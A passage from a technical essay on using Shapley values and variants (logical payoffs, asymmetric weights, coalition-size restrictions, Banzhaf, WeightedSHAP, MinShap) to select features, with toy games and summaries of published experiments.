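We can use the same idea in the earlier games by giving a payoff of 1 to coalitions that reach the maximum and 0 to the rest. In the taxicab game, feature 3 then gets all the credit. In the example with three causes, each cause gets a third and the noisy summary gets nothing. In the secret-holder game, feature 1 gets ⅔ and the others get ⅙ each, so the top two features now form a best subset. Ignoring partial progress towards the maximum corrects the rankings in all three games.

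But an irreducible list is not always a shortest one, and the proof by Létoffé and colleagues rules out credit only for features that appear in no irreducible list. Suppose a bank approves anyone who has both a guarantor and collateral, or who has a steady job and at least two of ten supporting documents. An applicant has all of these. The shortest list that settles the approval is the guarantor and the collateral, so the job is unneeded. But under the logical payoff, the job scores 0.49, the guarantor and the collateral 0.17 each, and each document less than 0.02. The job gets so much credit because it can complete a list with any two of the ten documents. The two highest-scoring features are therefore the job and either the guarantor or the collateral, and neither pair settles the approval.

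Whether the original SHAP values are wrong depends on their purpose. Huang and Marques-Silva quote a claim from early work on Shapley explanations that features without influence on the prediction get zero credit, and they count a feature as influential only if it belongs to an irreducible list. A defender of SHAP could reply that feature 3 affects what we should expect before we learn feature 1, and that SHAP measures such changes in expectation. That reply does not help someone who wants the shortest sufficient list of facts.

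The logical payoff also makes exact scores harder to compute. Létoffé and colleagues show that for some classes of classifier the problem is NP-hard, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist, whereas fast algorithms exist for ordinary SHAP values. They therefore also tried a payoff that is easier to compute, the probability that the prediction stays the same when only the known features are fixed. Across 112 inputs to six small decision trees, the SHAP program ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one 43 times. The modified version never did, though the new payoff doesn't guarantee this in general. The trees came from earlier work on SHAP's failures, so the count is weak evidence of how common such failures are.

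### Evidence from benchmark data

In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) compared feature rankings from the SHAP program with those based on the logical payoff on larger problems, and found essentially no correlation. Their data included census records, spam emails, DNA sequences and images of handwritten digits. They tested 50 cases from each table of data and 20 images, and compared the top five features, with most of the weight on the top three.

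To make the calculation feasible, Marques-Silva and colleagues treated a coalition as sufficient if no row in the sample matched the case on those features but had a different prediction. This can happen by chance when a value is rare. If only one email in the sample contains a certain word, that word alone appears sufficient for the email's prediction, even if the model would classify other emails containing it differently. They acknowledge that such explanations are exact for the sample but may not be for the model. Their comparison shows that the payoff can change the ranking a great deal in practice. It does not show which ranking would select better features, because they compared only rankings and running times and did not retrain models on the top features.

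Approximation may explain part of the disagreement. Huang and Marques-Silva had earlier compared the SHAP program's rankings with exact ones for decision trees trained on six public data sets. The program put every pair of features in the right order for only 113 of 3,200 inputs (3.5%). For about 70% of inputs, it got at most eight pairs wrong. A modeller who uses the program can keep the wrong features even when the exact Shapley ranking is right.

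Shida and colleagues tried their significance test for features chosen by Shapley value on simulated and real data. When no feature had any effect, the test gave false positives about 5% of the time, as intended. On eight real data sets with samples of 60 rows, the selected feature was significant in 26% to 98% of trials.

We cannot tell from the trials on real data how many selected features were unneeded. Shida and colleagues assume that the selected features are relevant, so they count every significant result as a success. A calculation in their appendix shows that if the procedure selects two correlated features and each enters the regression as a single term, the two features can have the same null hypothesis. In the house example, a test of the room count would then be significant because floor area affects the price.

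Reyero Lobo and colleagues similarly warn that keeping the k features with the highest scores gives no control over how many of them are irrelevant. They add that this may still work well for someone who only wants a small, accurate model. To find out how often it does with real data, researchers would have to compare the top k features with the best subset of the same size, judging both by the accuracy of refitted models on new data.

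Some recent statistical work treats crediting unneeded features as a reasonable goal. In *Disentangled Feature Importance*, Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026) recommend measuring what a feature adds to all the others when the goal is to choose features, decide which data to collect, or compress a model. For explaining a model with correlated inputs, they want scores that show which measurements carry the predictive signal, even if several carry the same signal. Their method converts the features into independent components, scores them, and passes the scores back to the original features.

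For linear models with normally distributed features, the method reproduces a division of R² that Abraham Genizi proposed in 1993. In the house example, this division gives the room count 20% and floor area 80%, as the Shapley value does. When there are two features and only one affects the outcome, both methods give the other a share of R² equal to half the squared correlation between the two features. Du and colleagues warn that their scores don't measure how much a feature would improve a model's predictions, and they do not recommend using them for feature selection.

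## Fixing the dominant feature before dividing the credit

In the taxicab game, features 1 and 2 get all their credit from coalitions that lack feature 3. Fryer and colleagues mention a possible remedy, which is to identify the dominant feature, keep it in every coalition, and then compute Shapley values for the others. A feature is dominant here if it has the highest payoff alone and belongs to every best subset.

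If d is the fixed feature, the others play a new game with the payoff function

C_d(S) = C(S ∪ {d}) − C({d})

where S is any set of the other features. Their scores add up to C(F) − C({d}), and d keeps C({d}). Fixing feature 3 in the taxicab game makes every payoff in the new game zero, so features 1 and 2 are null players and feature 3 keeps all 10 points.

Fryer and colleagues add that anyone who has reached this stage may no longer need feature selection. This is true in the taxicab game, where a modeller who has noticed that feature 3 alone matches the full set already has the best subset. The objection is weaker in the bank example, where the modeller who fixes the deposit-or-withdrawal feature must still choose which features to add. It also doesn't apply if something other than the payoffs determines what to fix. For example, a clinic that records every patient's age anyway may want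 to know which further measurements are worth paying for.

### Letting the dominant feature arrive first

Fixing d has the same effect as using only the orders of arrival in which d comes first. In the taxicab game, these orders are 3, 1, 2 and 3, 2, 1, and both give scores of 0, 0 and 10.

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, studied the general version, in which each order π has a weight w(π) and the weights add up to one:

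φᵢ = Σ w(π) · [C(Pᵢ ∪ {i}) − C(Pᵢ)]

As before, Pᵢ is the set of features that arrive before i. Equal weights of 1/n! give the ordinary Shapley value.

Unequal weights break the symmetry axiom. If the data include floor area in both square metres and square feet, putting the first column ahead of the second gives the first all the credit. The other three axioms still hold. Frye and colleagues write that only this family of scores satisfies all three, but *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) gives a result by Robert Weber that also requires monotonicity, which means that no feature scores below zero if adding features never lowers the payoff.

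Without the extra condition, a rule for dividing credit can produce scores that no weighting of orders could. In the taxicab game, suppose we give feature 1 the whole dividend of each pair it belongs to, feature 2 the dividend of {2, 3}, and feature 3 the dividend of the full group. The scores are −3, 0 and 13. Dividing every game's dividends this way satisfies efficiency, additivity and the null player axiom, but no weighting of orders could give feature 1 a negative score, because adding it never lowers a payoff.

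Additivity also depends on choosing the weights without looking at the payoffs. Suppose A and B are worth 2 and 1 alone in one game, 1 and 2 alone in another, and 2 together in both. Fixing the stronger feature in each game gives A and B total scores of 2 each. When the two games are added, each feature is worth 3 alone and the pair is worth 4, so fixing either feature gives it 3 and the other 1. A rule that fixes the dominant feature in each game is therefore not additive.

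Frye and colleagues wanted explanations that respect cause and effect, so they used unequal weights. In one experiment, they trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and put age, sex, native country and race ahead of features such as marital status and education. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it gets credit for the information it carries about the later features.

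Causal knowledge can be used to put causes before their effects, or effects before their causes. Neither order reliably finds the best subset in the earlier examples.

| Example | Causes first | Effects first | Best subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain: X₁ affects X₂, which affects X₃ | 1 each | X₃ 3, others 0 | X₃ |
| Noisy summary: X₁, X₂ and X₃ affect Z | Z 0, others 0.25 each | Z 0.563, others 0.063 each | X₁, X₂, X₃ |
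| Two switches: Z affects A and B | Z 0.324, others 0.038 each | Z 0, others 0.2 each | A, B |

In the chain, putting causes first gives the two unneeded features 67% of the credit, compared with 39% under the ordinary Shapley value. *cc-Shapley* (2026) also describes inconsistent behaviour when a feature M lies between another feature X and the outcome. If X affects M and M affects the outcome, putting causes first gives X credit. If instead the outcome affects M and M affects X, M comes first and X gets nothing. M alone is the best subset in both cases.

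Another possible rule, which *Beyond Shapley* (Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola, 2026) suggests, applies when one feature is a function of another. We can then exclude the orders in which it comes before the other. In the bank example, j is a function of k, so it would always come after k and score zero. But the rule fails for the lender who sets credit limits by total income. The total is a function of wages and other income, so it would come after both and score zero, even though the total by itself is the only best subset.

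Frye and colleagues also propose a use in feature selection. They divide the features into two groups, U and V, and admit only orders in which all of U comes before all of V. The scores in V then add up to C(F) − C(U), the payoff lost by dropping V. This number is useful, but we can get it from the two payoffs without computing any Shapley values, and we still have to choose the features in U.

One test used one-second brain recordings, with their 178 time steps ordered by time. The scores fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 steps, and their running totals closely matched the accuracy of models trained only on the steps up to that point. So the later steps add little to the first 25. Each recording starts at an arbitrary moment, so this doesn't mean the first 25 steps are special.

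### When one fix is not enough

In the bank example, fixing d makes the unneeded feature's score larger.

| Fixed features | d | j | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 25/3 | 1/3 | 4/3 |
| d | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| d and k | 6 | 0 | 4 |

Only the order d, j, k gives j any credit. Fixing d first leaves two of the six possible orders, including this one, so j's credit triples. Fixing k as well removes that credit.

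This suggests fixing the feature with the highest Shapley value, recomputing the others' scores, and repeating until the remaining scores are all zero. If adding features never lowers the payoff, the remaining scores are all zero exactly when the fixed features reach the highest payoff.

Repeated fixing is similar to forward selection, a standard greedy method that starts with no features and keeps adding the one that raises the payoff most. Forward selection uses only the immediate gain, while repeated fixing averages the gains over coalitions of the features not yet fixed. Forward selection also takes much less computation, because choosing k of n features requires at most kn models, whereas exact Shapley values need all 2ⁿ payoffs in the first round alone.

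Both methods work in the secret-holder game, in which features 2 and 3 are identical thermometers and feature 1 records their error. If we fix feature 2, feature 1 adds 3 whether or not feature 3 is present, and feature 3 adds nothing. Their scores are 3 and 0, which leads to {1, 2}, one of the best subsets. The subset {1, 3} is just as good, so feature 2 is replaceable rather than strictly dominant, but fixing it does no harm here.

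Fixing the strongest feature does lead to the wrong choice when that feature is the noisy summary, Z. Z has the highest payoff alone, 9/16, and the highest Shapley value, but the best model does not need it. Once we fix Z, only 3/4 − 9/16 = 3/16 remains to divide among the causes, so each gets 1/16. A modeller who can keep three features then keeps Z and two causes, the same result as with rank-and-keep.

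With no limit on the number of features, both methods add all three causes and reach the maximum R² of 3/4. A backward pass, which removes features that have become redundant, then drops Z, but it must run after all three causes have been added. With only Z and two causes in the model, removing Z lowers R² by 1/8 and removing a cause lowers it by only 1/24, so a backward pass would remove a cause.

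Stopping early is also risky, because each cause adds more than the one before. After Z, the causes add 1/48, 1/24 and 1/8 in turn, so someone who stopped when the next feature added less than 0.03 would keep only Z.

The leave-one-out score is a better guide to which features to fix in these games. If extra features never lower the payoff, a feature i with a positive score belongs to every best subset, since no subset without it can do better than C(F∖{i}). Fixing all such features gives a best subset in three of the games: {3} in the taxicab game, {d, k} in the bank example and the three causes in the noisy-summary example. In the secret-holder game, this gives {1}, and adding either thermometer completes a best subset.

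This takes only n + 1 models. However, it finds no feature to fix in the income example, where every leave-one-out score is zero. With real data the scores are estimates, so a modeller would also need to test which ones are reliably positive.

### When greedy selection has a guarantee

The main guarantee for forward selection applies to payoffs with diminishing gains, a property known as submodularity. A payoff function is submodular if a feature never adds more to a larger coalition than to a smaller one inside it:

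C(A ∪ {i}) − C(A) ≥ C(B ∪ {i}) − C(B) whenever A is a subset of B and i is outside B

If extra features also never lower the payoff, k rounds of forward selection reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best payoff possible with k features. George Nemhauser and colleagues proved this in 1978.

Adding all k features of the best choice to the current set would close the remaining gap. Because gains diminish, the gains from adding each one alone add up to at least that gap, so one of them must close at least 1/k of it. Forward selection adds a feature that does at least as well, so after k rounds the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original, which is less than 1/e.

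The taxicab payoff meets this condition. *Three-Objective Integral R2 Subset Selection* (2026) includes a short proof for any payoff that equals the value of the coalition's best member. A new feature adds the amount by which it beats the current best, or nothing if it doesn't. The current best can only rise as the coalition grows, so the amount a given feature adds can't increase.

The secret-holder payoff is not submodular, because feature 1 adds nothing to the empty coalition but 3 to {2}. Cheng, Balasubramaniam and colleagues (2022) explain in *Greedy Modality Selection via Approximate Submodular Maximization* that mutual information is submodular if the features are independent once we know the outcome. A thermometer reading and its error log badly violate this condition, because either one determines the other once we know the true temperature. *One budget, many labels* (2026) relies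 on the same condition for its greedy guarantee, but Cheng and colleagues consider the condition restrictive for individual features.

*Submodular meets Spectral* (Das and Kempe, 2011) replaces the yes-or-no condition for R² with a submodularity ratio, γ. This is the smallest ratio, across sets of features, of the sum of the features' separate gains to their joint gain. Forward selection reaches at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the best payoff.

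In the noisy-summary example, the worst case is adding the three causes to Z. Separately they add 3 × 1/48 = 1/16, and together they add 3/16, so γ is 1/3. The guarantee is only 28%, but forward selection with three features reaches 0.625/0.75, or 83%. Das and Kempe observe that greedy methods often perform well on highly correlated data. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) uses forward selection to choose benchmarks and finds that the method does much better than the guarantee.

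*Automatic Rank Determination for Low-Rank Adaptation via Submodular Function Maximization* (2025) notes that greedy methods can perform arbitrarily badly without such conditions. Suppose a light is on exactly when two switches match. Each switch is worth nothing alone, but together they are worth 10. A third feature adds 1, or nothing if both switches are already known. Forward selection picks the third feature first, so with a limit of two features it ends with a payoff of 1 instead of 10. The Shapley values are 14/3 for each switch and 2/3 for the third feature, so rank-and-keep correctly chooses the two switches.

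Rank-and-keep can also beat forward selection when gains diminish. Suppose two alarms each cover 7 rooms, with no overlap, and a third covers 4 rooms from each. The best pair is the first two alarms, which cover 14 rooms. Forward selection starts with the third, because it covers 8, and ends with 11. The Shapley values are 5, 5 and 4, so rank-and-keep chooses the best pair.

The reverse happens with duplicates. Suppose two identical columns are worth 10, whether the model uses one or both, and an independent feature always adds 4. The Shapley values are 5, 5 and 4, the same as for the alarms, but now the duplicates have the two highest values.

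| Game | Features chosen | Best payoff | Rank-and-keep | Forward selection | Repeated fixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | 2 | 14 | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| Alarms | 2 | 14 | 14 | 11 | 14 |
| Matching switches | 2 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Secret holder | 2 | 10 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Noisy summary | 3 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 |

Repeated fixing does best here because it uses more than the immediate gain and accounts for earlier choices. But we chose these games to illustrate particular failures, so the table doesn't show how often each method would do best in practice.

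The known guarantee for rank-and-keep is much weaker than the one for forward selection. *Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studies the choice of training examples rather than features, but its theorem covers any payoff with diminishing gains. Keeping the k features with the highest Shapley values achieves at least (1 − c)² of the best payoff, where the curvature c is one minus the smallest ratio of a feature's leave-one-out score to its solo payoff. A single redundant feature makes that ratio zero and c equal to 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing for the taxicab game, the duplicates or the alarms.

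Chi and colleagues also computed optimal selections for small problems from eight data sets. Ranking by Shapley value was the best of nine existing methods on three of them, but its accuracy, averaged over all selection sizes, was 9% to 24% below the optimum. Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, add that such rankings can select duplicates, because an example's score doesn't change once a similar one has been chosen. To address this, they score the examples separately for different parts of the task, then select them greedily.

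Cheng and colleagues compare greedy selection with ranking by maximum contribution and ranking by Shapley value. Their features are whole sources of data, such as sensors, and their payoff is mutual information. If the sources are independent given the outcome, a source's largest contribution to any coalition is its solo payoff, so ranking by maximum contribution ignores overlap between sources. If the sources are also independent without conditioning on the outcome, the Shapley value equals the solo payoff too, but this extra assumption rules out the redundancy that causes the problem in the taxicab game.

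The experiments compare greedy selection with the maximum-contribution ranking and with random choice. On images of handwritten digits cut into 49 patches, greedy selection came close to the maximum payoff with only seven patches, spread across the image. The ranking favoured patches near the centre and did slightly worse for small subsets. When 45 traffic sensors were used to predict the day of the week, greedy selection was clearly more accurate for small subsets, while the ranking did worse than random choice. The experiments did not include a Shapley ranking, which might have done better than the maximum-contribution ranking because Shapley values partly account for overlap between features.

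## Restricting or reweighting coalition sizes

Fixing a feature removes every coalition that lacks it, but the modeller must first know which feature to fix. Choosing coalitions by size doesn't require knowing this. In the taxicab game, features 1 and 2 get five sixths of their credit from joining the empty coalition, so leaving that coalition out would remove most of their credit.

### Contributions by coalition size

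Let mᵢ(s) be the average amount that feature i adds to a coalition of s other features. The Shapley value gives every size the same total weight, so it is the plain average

φᵢ = (1/n) · [mᵢ(0) + mᵢ(1) + … + mᵢ(n − 1)]

*WeightedSHAP* (Kwon and Zou, 2022) starts from this form. The first term is the payoff from the feature alone, and the last is the feature's leave-one-out score.

| Game and feature | Size 0 | Size 1 | Size 2 | Shapley value |
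|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxicab: feature 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Taxicab: feature 2 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Taxicab: feature 3 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Secret holder: feature 1 (the error log) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Secret holder: feature 2 or 3 (a thermometer) | 7 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Bank: d (deposit or withdrawal) | 6 | 9 | 10 | 25/3 |
| Bank: j (small or large) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Bank: k (exact amount) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4/3 |

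In the taxicab game, the unneeded features get their credit from the small coalitions. In the bank example, the unneeded feature j gets all of its credit from joining the size-1 coalition containing only d.

Fryer and colleagues use the secret-holder game to criticise giving every coalition size equal weight, because a feature that does badly alone can lose a lot of credit even if nobody wants a one-feature model. They expected that controlling the coalition sizes would help in this game and in their simulated version of it, but did not test this.

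### Which sizes to leave out

Whether it helps depends on which sizes we leave out. The table averages the contributions over the sizes that remain.

| Sizes kept | Taxicab: 1, 2, 3 | Secret holder: 1, 2, 3 | Bank: d, j, k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1.5, 4.5, 7.5 | 1.5, 6, 6 | 7.5, 0.5, 1 |
| all | 1, 3, 6 | 2, 4, 4 | 8.33, 0.33, 1.33 |
| 1 and 2 | 0, 1, 4 | 3, 2.5, 2.5 | 9.5, 0.5, 2 |
| 2 only | 0, 0, 3 | 3, 0, 0 | 10, 0, 2 |

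Leaving out the largest coalition size makes the results worse in the first two games. The unneeded taxicab features get 44% of the credit instead of 40%, and the error log's score falls further below the thermometers' scores. Leaving out the empty coalition cuts the unneeded features' share in the taxicab game to 20%. It also puts the error log first in the secret-holder game, so the top two features form a best subset. In the bank example, leaving out either the largest size or the empty coalition raises j's score, because j's credit comes from the sizes in between.

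The simulated secret-holder data behave similarly. The payoffs reported by Fryer and colleagues give Shapley values of about 0.49 for feature 1, 0.52 for feature 2 and 0.51 for feature 3. Without the empty coalition, the values become 0.735, 0.715 and 0.71, which puts feature 1 first. With only coalitions of sizes 0 and 1, feature 1 gets 0.11, while features 2 and 3 get 0.19 and 0.175. So the expectation was right for this example, provided the restriction removes small coalitions.

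Leaving out the empty coalition is not enough for the noisy summary, Z. The payoffs that Ma and Tourani give for every subset lead to these scores:

| Sizes kept | Z | Each cause |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.448 | 0.212 |
| all (0 to 3) | 0.255 | 0.165 |
| 1 to 3 | 0.153 | 0.137 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.063 | 0.118 |
| 3 only | 0 | 0.125 |

Z still ranks first when we leave out coalitions of size 0, and loses its lead only when we also leave out those of size 1. A modeller can't determine from the scores alone how many sizes to leave out.

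Matching the coalition size to the model, by counting only what each feature adds to k − 1 others when k features are wanted, also fails. For a pair in the secret-holder game, coalitions of size 1 give the log 3 and each thermometer 5. For three features in the noisy-summary example, coalitions of size 2 give Z 0.125 and each cause 0.111. This happens because a feature's contribution depends on how bad the coalition was before it joined, as well as how good it is afterwards. The log and a thermometer are worth 10 together. The thermometer gets all 10 for joining the log, which is worthless alone, while the log gets only 3 for joining a thermometer.

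### The contribution-selection algorithm

Cohen and colleagues built a limit on coalition size into their selection method, the contribution-selection algorithm. Its forward version works as follows:

1. Start with no features selected.
2. Sample many random orders, each containing only d of the remaining features. For every feature in an order, record how much it raises the classifier's accuracy when it joins the features before it. Every classifier also uses all the features selected so far, and is tested on separate validation data.
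3. Average these gains to get each feature's score.
4. If the best score is above a threshold, select the highest-scoring features, up to a set number per round, and go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.

The backward version starts with every feature. In each round, it removes a fixed number of the lowest-scoring features and rescores the rest. It stops when no score is below the threshold.

In each order, a feature joins at most d − 1 others besides those already selected, so the calculation leaves out large coalitions. Cohen and colleagues considered the full calculation impractical and assumed that important interactions usually involve far fewer features than the data contain. With d = 1, each feature gets credit only for what it adds to the features already selected, and the method becomes ordinary forward selection.

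In the toy games, this size limit helps the unneeded features. With d = 2, the first-round scores are those in the row for sizes 0 and 1, where these features do better than under the full Shapley value. The forward version still succeeds in the taxicab and secret-holder games if it selects one feature per round, but this is due to the rescoring, as in repeated fixing, and not to the size limit. Like repeated fixing, it fails on the noisy summary.

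Cohen and colleagues used the backward version with a threshold of zero, which would keep all three taxicab features because their scores are positive. With real data, a useless feature can lower validation accuracy and get a negative score, so the algorithm can remove it.

Cohen and colleagues tested the method on seven data sets with 278 to 20,000 features. On four of them, the forward version selected one feature per round with both d = 1 and d = 20, so comparing the two settings shows the effect of larger coalitions. The table gives test accuracy, with the number of selected features in brackets.

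| Data | Forward, d = 1 | Forward, d = 20 | Backward, d = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| News stories, first set | 92.4% (7) | 96.5% (10) | 98.6% (51) |
| News stories, second set | 91.4% (5) | 90.1% (14) | 93.2% (109) |
| Heart arrhythmia | 70% (5) | 74.2% (28) | 84.2% (21) |
| Internet advertisements | none selected | 95.6% (8) | 96.1% (158) |

The larger limit helped on three of the four datasets, most clearly on the advertisements. No single feature there improved the nearest-neighbour classifier, so with d = 1 the algorithm stopped before selecting anything. In the arrhythmia data, selecting one feature sometimes raised another's score considerably, as selecting a thermometer raises the score of its error log.

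The backward version had the best accuracy on five of the seven data sets, including one tie, and the second best on the other two. The competitors included linear support vector machines, random forests and rankings by mutual information. Some test sets were small, however. On a colon cancer data set with 22 test cases, the gap between 90.9% and 86.3% is a single case. The backward version also tended to keep many features, including 7,200 of 10,000 in another cancer data set, so its accuracy is weak evidence that it discards the unneeded ones.

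According to Cohen and colleagues, backward elimination did better because it is less affected by chance patterns in the data. With thousands of candidates, forward selection may pick a feature that helps by coincidence and then pass over a truly informative one. Backward elimination should keep the informative feature, because it helps on the validation data too. Cohen and colleagues did not compare limited coalitions with unlimited ones, so their results don't show that leaving out the large coalitions improved the selection.

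### Keeping only the largest size

The leave-one-out score goes to the opposite extreme and uses only the largest coalition. The features with positive scores form the best subset in the taxicab, bank and noisy-summary games, but not in the secret-holder game, where each thermometer can make up for the loss of the other.

*Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), a simulation study of importance measures, also notes this weakness. Leave-one-out scores can still guide selection if we remove one feature at a time and recompute the scores after each removal. After we remove one thermometer, the other's score rises from 0 to 10, so we keep it. Always removing the feature with the lowest score reaches the best payoff in all five games used earlier to compare rank-and-keep with forward selection, whereas repeated fixing fails on the noisy summary.

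But those games were chosen to show where other methods fail, and this procedure also fails in some cases. In the income example, every score is zero, so the procedure may remove the total first and end up with two features instead of one.

The procedure can also produce a poor selection when the model has to be very small. Suppose the noisy summary, Z, has a noise variance of only 0.04. Z alone then has an R² of 0.7475, but the procedure removes it first because its leave-one-out score is zero, while each cause scores about 0.0025. A model limited to one feature would then use a cause, which has an R² of 0.25. A leave-one-out score measures what a feature adds to the full set, which may be a poor guide to what it adds to a small one.

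The scores are also hard to estimate from real data. Kwon and Zou simulated 100 equally correlated features and compared the estimated contributions at each coalition size with the exact ones. The relative error was largest for the leave-one-out score.

*Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021) nevertheless argues that leave-one-out scores, or a version adjusted for correlation, may be preferable to Shapley values for routine regression. If several features are perfectly correlated, the confidence interval for the adjusted score becomes infinitely wide. The paper considers this appropriate because no data could separate the importance of one such feature from that of the others. The Shapley value instead divides the credit among them.

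### Giving every coalition the same weight

Instead of leaving sizes out, we can keep them all and change their weights:

φᵢ = w₀mᵢ(0) + w₁mᵢ(1) + … + wₙ₋₁mᵢ(n − 1)

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to one. Game theorists call such a score a semivalue. The Shapley value is the only semivalue that satisfies efficiency, as Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026) note in *Seeing Through Distractions*, so any other choice of weights gives up that axiom.

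The best-known alternative is the Banzhaf value, which John Banzhaf used in the 1960s to study weighted voting. It gives every coalition the same weight, so sizes with more coalitions get more total weight. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) compares the two sets of weights for eight players. The empty coalition gets 12.5% of the weight under the Shapley value but 1/128, or 0.8%, under the Banzhaf value, which gives 27% to each of sizes 3 and 4.

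With three features, the change is small. The Banzhaf weights for sizes 0, 1 and 2 are ¼, ½ and ¼.

| Game | Shapley values | Banzhaf values |
|---|---|---|
| Taxicab: 1, 2, 3 | 1, 3, 6 | 0.75, 2.75, 5.75 |
| Secret holder: 1, 2, 3 | 2, 4, 4 | 2.25, 4.25, 4.25 |
| Bank: d, j, k | 8.33, 0.33, 1.33 | 8.5, 0.5, 1.5 |
| Noisy summary: Z, each cause | 0.255, 0.165 | 0.242, 0.154 |

The unneeded taxicab features still get 38% of the total, j's score rises, and the log and the causes still rank too low.

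Using the Banzhaf value makes more difference when there are many similar features. In the example with one accurate thermometer and nine cheap ones, each cheap thermometer adds something only to the empty coalition, which is one of the 512 coalitions it can join. Its Banzhaf value is 9/512, or about 0.02, compared with a Shapley value of 0.9. The accurate thermometer has a Banzhaf value of 1.02, so the cheap ones together get 13% of the total instead of 81%.

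Nagarajan and colleagues prove that moving weight towards larger coalitions never raises a feature's score if the feature's average contribution never rises as the coalition grows. The condition holds for Z and for both unneeded taxicab features, but not for j, whose average contribution rises before it falls. It also holds for feature 3 in the taxicab game, so a falling score does not show that a feature is unneeded.

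They developed the result for image classifiers, where part of an image may support the right answer only when little else is visible. In one experiment, they put a red marker on every dog picture and some of the cat pictures. The marker could then count against "cat" in a complete picture of a cat. In this experiment and on natural images, the average contribution of such distractors fell almost linearly as more of the image was shown. Contributions can therefore shrink with coalition size in image classifiers as well as in toy games, although these experiments explained single predictions and did not select features.

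Nagarajan and colleagues also warn against putting nearly all the weight on very large or very small coalitions. A feature may be useful in a small set and become less useful only as other features join it. *FW-Shapley* (2025), which estimates weighted Shapley values quickly, also cautions that extreme settings skew the distribution over coalition sizes, which is not ideal in practice.

### Learning the weights

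Kwon and Zou's WeightedSHAP chooses the weights from data. They argue that ranking features does not require the efficiency axiom, because multiplying every score by the same positive number breaks the axiom without changing the order.

They use the same payoff as SHAP with conditional removal. To judge a ranking for one case, they reveal the features one at a time, from largest to smallest absolute score. After each step, they record the gap between the model's average prediction given the revealed features and its prediction given all the features. The recovery error is the sum of these gaps, and a good ranking keeps it small.

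Kwon and Zou simulated 100 features with a correlation of 0.6, of which only the first 20 directly affected the outcome. The recovery error was 1.65 for the Shapley value and 1.49 for the leave-one-out score, even though the leave-one-out score was harder to estimate. They concluded that large coalitions carried the most useful signal, but that averaging over several sizes would reduce the estimation error.

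WeightedSHAP therefore tries 13 sets of weights and keeps the one with the lowest recovery error. The candidates include the solo contribution, the leave-one-out score and the Shapley value. Most of the others belong to the Beta Shapley family, in which two parameters, α and β, shift the weight between small and large coalitions. Tian and colleagues explain that a larger α favours small coalitions. In the simulation, WeightedSHAP reduced the recovery error to 0.77.

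Some of this improvement follows from how WeightedSHAP chooses its weights. It chooses them separately for each case, using the same error that the comparison reports. Since the Shapley value is one of the candidates, WeightedSHAP can't do worse on that measure.

Kwon and Zou also measured how well the revealed features predicted the actual outcomes, which the algorithm does not optimise directly. On data about the noise made by aircraft wings, WeightedSHAP reached a mean squared error of 0.53 with ten features, a level that the Shapley ranking never reached. On credit card fraud data, it reached an AUC of 0.995 with 14 features, and the Shapley ranking always stayed below that. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.)

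These data sets contain many features that the best model may not need. Kwon and Zou tripled the number of columns by adding weighted sums of the original features plus random noise, so the new columns are noisy summaries like Z. They measured how quickly a ranking recovers predictions but did not report how often the added columns ranked above the original ones.

The experiments test how features are ranked by their influence on a fitted model's predictions, which is different from feature selection. The model stays the same, and a second model estimates what it would predict from the revealed features. The ranking can also differ from case to case. The amount may come first for one transaction and the time for another, but someone who wants to stop collecting a feature has to drop it for every transaction.

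Kwon and Zou report that small coalitions work better for valuing training examples, because they make mislabelled examples easier to detect, while large coalitions can be better for explaining predictions. They recommend choosing the weights to suit the user's purpose. For feature selection, that would mean judging each set of weights by the accuracy of models refitted on the features it selects.

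Shi and Zhao (2026), in *Min-Marginal Power Indices for Multi-Objective Feature Selection*, did refit the models. As a comparison for their own method, they deleted the same number of features by estimated Banzhaf value, by mean absolute SHAP value or at random, and then trained XGBoost on the rest. They used six data sets, but deleted a substantial share of the features in only two.

| Data | Average number deleted | All features | Banzhaf | SHAP | Chance |
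|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madelon (AUC) | 43.6 of 100 | 0.788 | 0.788 | 0.799 | 0.714 |
| Abalone (R²) | 2.2 of 8 | 0.540 | 0.517 | 0.533 | 0.503 |

Both scores beat chance on these two data sets, and SHAP did slightly better than Banzhaf. Across all six data sets, Shi and Zhao found no significant difference between the methods. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights, because the Banzhaf values came from refitted models and the SHAP values from a single fitted one. Madelon consists mostly of irrelevant features, so it mainly tests whether a score can separate relevant features from noise. It is harder to tell a needed feature from a good substitute, and the toy games suggest that changing the weights will not always be enough to do so.

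## Replacing the average with a minimum, a maximum or a ranking

A weighted average credits an unneeded feature whenever the feature helps some coalition with nonzero weight, so several methods drop the average. MinShap uses only a feature's smallest marginal contribution, maximum-contribution importance uses only the largest, and lexicographic excellence uses the ranking of the coalitions instead of the contributions.

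### The smallest contribution

In MinShap, Zheng and Raskutti score a feature by the least that it adds to any coalition:

φᵢ(min) = min [C(S ∪ {i}) − C(S)], taken over every coalition S that lacks i

In the taxicab game, features 1 and 2 add nothing once feature 3 is present, so their MinShap scores are both 0. Feature 3 scores 3, because the least it ever adds is the 3 it adds when feature 2 is already present. In the chain of three variables, where the solo payoffs are 1, 2 and 3, the MinShap scores are 0, 0 and 1.

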